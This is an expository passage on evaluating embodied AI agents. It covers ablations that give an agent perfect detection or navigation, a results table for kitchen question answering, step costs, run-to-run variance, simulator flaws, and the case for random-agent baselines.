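Suppose an agent that has to bring two objects together in three pushes succeeds 30 percent of the time. The first repair raises this to 40 percent. The second, which corrects its predictions of what each push will do, raises it to 75, and the third, which corrects its planning, raises it to 95. The agent's main weakness is prediction, because the second repair produced the largest gain. The remaining failures probably come from errors in carrying out the plan. If the second repair had changed nothing and the third had still raised the score to 95, the main weakness would have been planning.

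Gordon and colleagues made two repairs of this kind to their own agent. First they replaced its object detector with perfect information about the objects in view, and then they also gave it a perfect navigator, which took the shortest path to wherever the agent decided to go. The figures are percentages of correct answers in unfamiliar kitchens:

| | Is there one? | How many? | Is it in or on something? |
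|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Agent | 68.5 | 30.4 | 58.7 |
| With perfect detection | 86.6 | 35.3 | 70.9 |
| With perfect detection and navigation | 88.6 | 48.4 | 72.5 |
| People (small sample) | 90 | 80 | 90 |

Perception caused nearly all the trouble with the first kind of question. Counting was still far below the human level after both repairs, so the agent was either searching badly or failing to add up what it had found. Thomason and colleagues' results suggest that it was searching badly. Their model received a complete map of the objects and averaged 88.3 percent over the three kinds of question. Even if it answered the other two kinds perfectly, it must have counted correctly at least about 65 percent of the time.

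The order of the repairs can affect the result, so it helps to test each repair alone as well as in sequence. Giving an agent perfect navigation may seem useless if the agent cannot recognize a fork, and very useful once it can. A repair may also be imperfect. In Das and colleagues' experiments, a model that received the views along the shortest path ranked the correct answer slightly lower than some agents that found their own way, because the shortest path does not always end with a good view. Extra information can even reduce accuracy, as it did when Claude Opus 4.7 received the correct initial state for physics diagrams.

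### What it costs to let a system act

Gordon and colleagues' agent averaged about 590 steps per question, or about 1.1 million steps for the 1,920 test questions. A VLM that chose every step would have to run 1.1 million times, compared with 1,920 times for the same number of questions about pictures. People needed only 43 to 82 steps per question, and limiting agents to a similar number would considerably reduce the computation required. Agents that are slow but correct would then fail, so the designer should report results for more than one step limit.

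Scores also vary more, because one early wrong turn can change everything an agent sees afterwards. A single run of each condition, as in Garg and colleagues' study, does not show how much of a difference between conditions is due to chance. A large number of questions can also give a false sense of precision. IQUAD V1's 1,920 test questions about unfamiliar rooms come from only five kitchens, so an agent that gets stuck behind one kitchen's table may fail hundreds of them.

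Simulators have flaws that may not show in a score. In Gordon and colleagues' kitchens, the command "open" applies to whichever openable object is nearest the center of the view, so an agent trying to open the microwave may open a drawer instead. Garg and colleagues' simulator could list an object as visible when it covered only about 33 pixels. A model that missed such an object lost points, though the test was partly at fault.

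Luck is a bigger problem when an agent has many attempts. If a random push has a probability *p* of achieving the goal, and the chance stays about the same from push to push, the probability of succeeding at least once in *T* pushes is

1 − (1 − p)^T

If only one of 40 possible pushes is useful, an agent that chooses each push at random has a 12 percent chance of making it at least once in five pushes and a 92 percent chance in 100. Researchers should therefore run a random agent on every interactive test, with the same action budget as the system being tested, just as they should run a model that can't see the images on every visual test.

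A question test avoids most of these problems. Every system receives the same evidence, one mistake does not affect the next question, and a designer can change a single detail and ask again. It can also cover thousands of situations with the effort of running a few long episodes. But it gives the system no chance to decide what it needs to find out, and a model that correctly predicts the result of each push may still choose the wrong push.
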